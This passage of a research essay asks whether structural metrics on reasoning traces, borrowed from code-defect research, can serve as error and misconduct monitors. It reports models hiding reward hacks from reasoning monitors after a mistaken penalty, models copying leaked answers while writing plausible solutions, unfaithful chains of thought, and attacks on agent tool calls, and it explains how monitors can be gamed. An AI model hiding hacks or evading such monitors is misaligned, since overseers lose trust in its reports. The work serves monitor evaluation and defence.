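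Structure also grows with size in both code and reasoning, because a longer function has room for more decisions and a longer trace has room for more branches. Xu and colleagues call partial correlation controlling for size the "gold standard" for validating a code metric, and a reasoning metric should pass the same test, with trace length as the control.

The link between structure and errors also depends on the model and the task. More review was associated with wrong answers in most of the models that Feng's group tested, but with right answers in Claude's mathematics. Althoubi found a similar reversal within a single model, using the entropy of the answer's tokens, a measure of the model's uncertainty as it writes the answer. Its AUROC was 0.803 on one benchmark and 0.389 on another. Entropy isn't a structural measure, but the reversal shows that a good result on one task may not carry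 over to another.

### Experiments that are easier with reasoning

The third premise is the weakest. A model can attempt the same question many times, so researchers can hold difficulty fixed, as Feng and colleagues did. But programmers usually write a module once. Among the code studies, the Maryland experiment, in which eight student teams wrote the same system, comes closest to repeated attempts.

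A program can also grade many of the answers, and it makes far fewer mistakes than the algorithms that label defects, though it still makes some. For example, Althoubi's grader marked an answer wrong if it couldn't match the answer to one of the options. Such answers tended to be longer, so length looked like a slightly better predictor on multiple-choice questions than it was.

Researchers can also test causes by editing traces. Feng and colleagues generated 11,520 continuations to test the effect of deleting a failed branch. The equivalent for code would be to remove a tangled passage from a module and have many programmers finish the module independently. AI coding agents may now make that affordable for code researchers.

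Finally, pooling training data from many tasks and models takes little more than computing time, whereas a company that wants other companies' defect records has to persuade them to share.

But these advantages help researchers evaluate monitors more than they help the monitors work. If a program can grade an answer, a team has little need for a monitor. Monitors would be most useful for work that no program can grade, such as legal analysis or research advice, but there they would have to rely on training data from other tasks, and current monitors do worst on tasks they weren't trained on. A user may also want only one answer, which rules out comparing attempts.

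### Problems that are worse with reasoning

Hopkins and Hatton had thirty years of defect records for one library, but developers replace models within months. Google announced its first Gemini 4 model on 30 September 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), a year after Feng and colleagues published their study of ten earlier models.

Important properties of a model can also go unnoticed until after its release. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its own chain of thought than any current model. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet. Such a model could presumably change the form of its reasoning without changing its answer.

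The monitor also depends on a second model, which draws the graph. If a team upgrades that model, the metrics can change even though the traces haven't.

A reasoning trace may also fail to reflect the model's computation. A control-flow graph describes the program that the computer will run, whereas the model writes the trace itself and can leave out what determined the answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews experiments in which models that used a hint said so in well under 20% of cases. It also describes a study in which Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had invented a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer. The invention was visible in the attribution graph but not in the text.

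*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, though not always faithful. Feng and colleagues assume that a trace reflects the model's reasoning and leave that question to later work. Their metric could predict errors even if the assumption were false, since unfaithful text can still be messier when the answer is wrong. In that case, the failed steps in the text might have little to do with the cause of the error.

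### Does reasoning have anything like churn?

The review ratio and the failed-step fraction are the closest equivalents to churn, because both measure how much a model reworks what it has already written. Feng and colleagues count deleting and rewinding earlier material as review, which sounds much like editing a file.

The resemblance between code churn and rework in a trace is limited, because a trace keeps everything. If a programmer rewrites a 100-line function five times, the function still has about 100 lines, and only the version history records the extra work. If a model attempts a calculation five times, all five attempts add to the trace's length. Churn can therefore provide information that a file's length doesn't, while a trace's length already includes the rework.

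Timing may also matter less in reasoning than in code. In the telephone switching system, recent changes predicted faults better than old ones. Feng and colleagues found almost no correlation between the depth of the first failed step in the graph and whether the answer was right. In their editing experiment, deleting the last failed branch helped more than deleting the first, but the traces in the last-branch test were further along and less likely to recover, so they had more room to improve.

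Agents offer a better analogy because an agent that works on a software project leaves a real version history. A monitor could count how often the agent edits the same file or reruns the same failing test. Researchers would have to compare these counts with the total length of the agent's record, since a longer task gives the agent more chances to do both.

### When a metric becomes a target

A metric that predicts errors well can stop doing so once people or models try to improve their scores. Suppose a function has 17 decisions, which gives it a cyclomatic complexity of 18, and the team's limit is 10. A programmer splits it into two functions with 8 and 9 decisions. These score 9 and 10, so both pass, but the program still has 17 decisions and its total complexity has risen to 19.

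There is little evidence that complexity limits reduce defects. *Thresholds for size and complexity metrics* examined a very large set of projects, mostly in Java. Files above the highest thresholds were usually more likely to contain a defect, but they consistently had fewer defects per line. For example, if a 1,000-line file has 5 defects and a typical 100-line file has 0.8, ten typical small files have 8 defects in the same total number of lines. Splitting the large file would not necessarily add defects, because its pieces may differ from files that were always small, but these results are no reason to expect fewer.

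Hopkins and Hatton note that cyclomatic complexity and the "goto" statement come up in court cases about software failures, although neither had a statistically significant relationship with defects in their library. Neither study followed teams before and after they adopted a limit, which would test the limit's effect directly.

The failed-step fraction would be a particularly bad target. If 5 of a trace's 20 steps failed, a model could lower the fraction from 0.25 to 0.14 by writing each of the 15 successful steps as two. It could also leave out remarks such as "Wait, that's wrong", or stop at its first wrong answer. Training a model to lower this metric could therefore teach it not to correct its mistakes. Using the fraction to choose among finished traces doesn't have this effect, unless the developer then trains the model on the chosen ones.

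*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which presents a method for rewarding good reasoning during training, accounts for this risk. It rates candidate metrics for how easily a model could raise them by changing a trace's style or verbosity, then chooses two that concern how the reasoning uses evidence, partly because they seemed harder to inflate.

Several of the programs that build reasoning graphs cut traces at words such as "wait", so a small edit to the prompt could change the graphs and any metric computed from them. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, found that phrases containing such words often went with high confidence. When they told seven models to avoid the phrases most associated with high confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in six. The gap also shrank in five when they told the models to use the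 same phrases more, so some of the reduction may come from having any extra instruction.

The best evidence of what pressure on reasoning does comes from an accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was applied to the model's written reasoning by mistake. Cheng quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

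If the 26% reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from 11 to 46 and openly mentioned ones falling from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted hacking-related terms would have shown a large improvement while the problem got worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably made the model mention hacks less often.

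The penalty affected what the model wrote about its shortcuts, not how its steps branched, so this result is only indirect evidence about structure. Structure might be harder to change, since a model may need its branches to solve the problem. But a model can also keep a branch and leave out the words that mark it, which is close to what happened here.

### Wrong answers and misconduct

A monitor that predicts wrong answers may be useless for detecting misconduct, because cheating often produces an answer that the grader marks as right. A model that finds the answer in a leaked file doesn't need to branch or backtrack, so a monitor trained on right and wrong answers would probably rate its trace as low-risk.

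A monitor that treats long reasoning traces as suspicious could even flag the more honest answers. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models became more honest the longer they reasoned, though the study measured whether a model recommended deception in a dilemma, not whether it deceived a user.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested a way to detect hacking that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. They trained small Qwen models on mathematics problems with a loophole, such as the right answer disguised as the problem's ID number. Some models learned to copy the answer while writing a plausible solution. Reasoning length changed similarly in models that hacked and models that didn't.

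Their method, TRACE, cuts a trace off at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records how often the answer earns the reward. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Here are two invented traces:

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model copies the answer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Model works it out | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.38 |

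A model that copies an answer can give it almost from the start, so it doesn't need most of its reasoning. In one test on mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, while a much larger language model that read the reasoning reached about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. F1 depends on how common hacking is. If half of the responses were hacks, a monitor that flagged every response would score 0.67.

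TRACE would also flag an easy question that the model can answer without reasoning, and it would miss a hack that takes as much work as doing the task. It measures how the model responds to an edit, not the structure of the trace, so it is better evidence for experiments on traces than for structural metrics.

The most direct test of structure comes from research on attacks against agents. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, represented each session as a graph of tool calls, linked by their order and by the data passed between them. The goal was to distinguish normal sessions from those in which an attacker had tampered with what the agent sent to a tool or got back. The table gives the AUROC on tasks held out of training.

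| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Graph with tool names and response lengths | 0.64 |
| Graph with the content of calls and responses | 0.92 |
| The same content, no graph (neural network) | 0.90 |
| The same content, no graph (decision trees) | 0.98 |

Structure added little or nothing once the detector had the content, partly because the attacks mostly replaced content and left the pattern of calls unchanged. An agent that had to make extra calls to misbehave might leave more structural evidence. The content scores may also be too high. Every attacked session came from one model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so a detector could learn that model's style. The attacks also came from outsiders, so the test didn't cover misconduct by the agent itself.

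Graphs of internal computation may be more promising. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studied models that look up documents before answering, and found that correct answers tended to have deeper, more connected attribution graphs than unfaithful answers did. Shen and colleagues use such graphs to detect unfaithful reasoning, but their method transfers poorly to and from algebra. However, unfaithful reasoning is not necessarily misconduct, and a model can misbehave while accurately describing what it is doing.

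Reading a model's reasoning is still a useful check for misconduct that requires planning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports that models often reveal their intent when a hack requires several steps of reasoning, but not when it is simple.

### A test protocol

A fair test of a structure-based monitor would include the following steps.

1. Fix the metric, its direction and the threshold before looking at the test data. Althoubi wrote down sixteen predictions in advance, and five turned out wrong. Wang and colleagues set TRACE's threshold at the model's average score before training, so they didn't need any labelled hacks.
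2. Hold out whole tasks, and keep every attempt at a question on the same side of the split. When Zavrak split sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the AUROC without content was 0.90 instead of 0.64.
3. Hold out whole model families, including models that learned from each other's traces. Two DeepSeek models that both imitated DeepSeek-R1 don't count as separate families. The marker words and the model that draws the graphs should stay the same, or the test should count the cost of adapting them.
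4. Score simple baselines on the same traces: length, the majority baseline and a count of words such as "wait". Then test whether the monitor adds anything to length. If the monitor chooses among several answers, it should also have to beat a majority vote.
5. Compare attempts at the same question. If a model gets 4 of 16 attempts wrong, there are 48 pairs of one wrong and one right attempt, and the score is the share of pairs in which the wrong one looks riskier. Length should go through the same comparison.
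6. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling questions, as Althoubi did, and not individual traces. Sixteen attempts at 100 questions contain much less information than attempts at 1,600 different questions.
7. Score the decision that the monitor is for. A test of review should count how many bad traces people find for a given amount of reading, since long traces take longer to check.

A score that ranks well can still lead to bad decisions. Althoubi cites a system that used confidence to route questions among three models and scored 0.36, below the 0.40 it would have scored by always using the middle model.

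### How the error rate changes the decision

The test should also use a realistic share of bad traces. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad traces and raises false alarms on 10% of good ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 traces if 30% are bad, as on a hard benchmark, and if 1% are bad.

| | 30% bad | 1% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad traces | 300 | 10 |
| Bad traces flagged | 240 | 8 |
| Good traces flagged | 70 | 99 |
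| Precision | 77% | 7.5% |
| Monitor's accuracy | 87% | 90% |
| Majority baseline's accuracy | 70% | 99% |

The monitor distinguishes good traces from bad equally well in both columns. For precision to reach 50% when 1% of traces are bad, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%. Zavrak's graph detector with content had nearly the same error rates, with 77% recall and false alarms on 11% of normal sessions. About 86% of the sessions in that data set were attacks, which would give a precision of about 98%. If 1% were attacks, precision would be about 7%.

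A monitor with a precision of 7.5% can still be useful. The 107 traces it flags include eight bad ones, while 107 traces chosen at random would include about one. Whether to use the monitor depends on how much worse it is to miss a bad trace than to review a trace. Suppose that one miss is as bad as k reviews, that reviewers recognise every bad trace they read, and that every review takes the same effort. If 1% of 1,000 traces are bad, the total loss, measured in reviews, is 107 + 2k with the monitor, 10k if reviewers read nothing, and 1,000 if they read everything. The monitor gives the smallest loss when k is between about 13 and 446. If 30% are bad, the losses are 310 + 60k, 300k and 1,000, and the monitor gives the smallest loss only when k is between about 1.3 and 11.5.

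These ranges don't overlap. If a team would do up to 50 reviews to avoid one miss, it should use the monitor when 1% of traces are bad and read everything when 30% are. To test the 1% case on a benchmark, researchers would need many more traces than most studies have used. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten bad traces, and the standard error of a recall of 80% would be about 13 percentage points. With 10,000 traces, it would be about 4 points.
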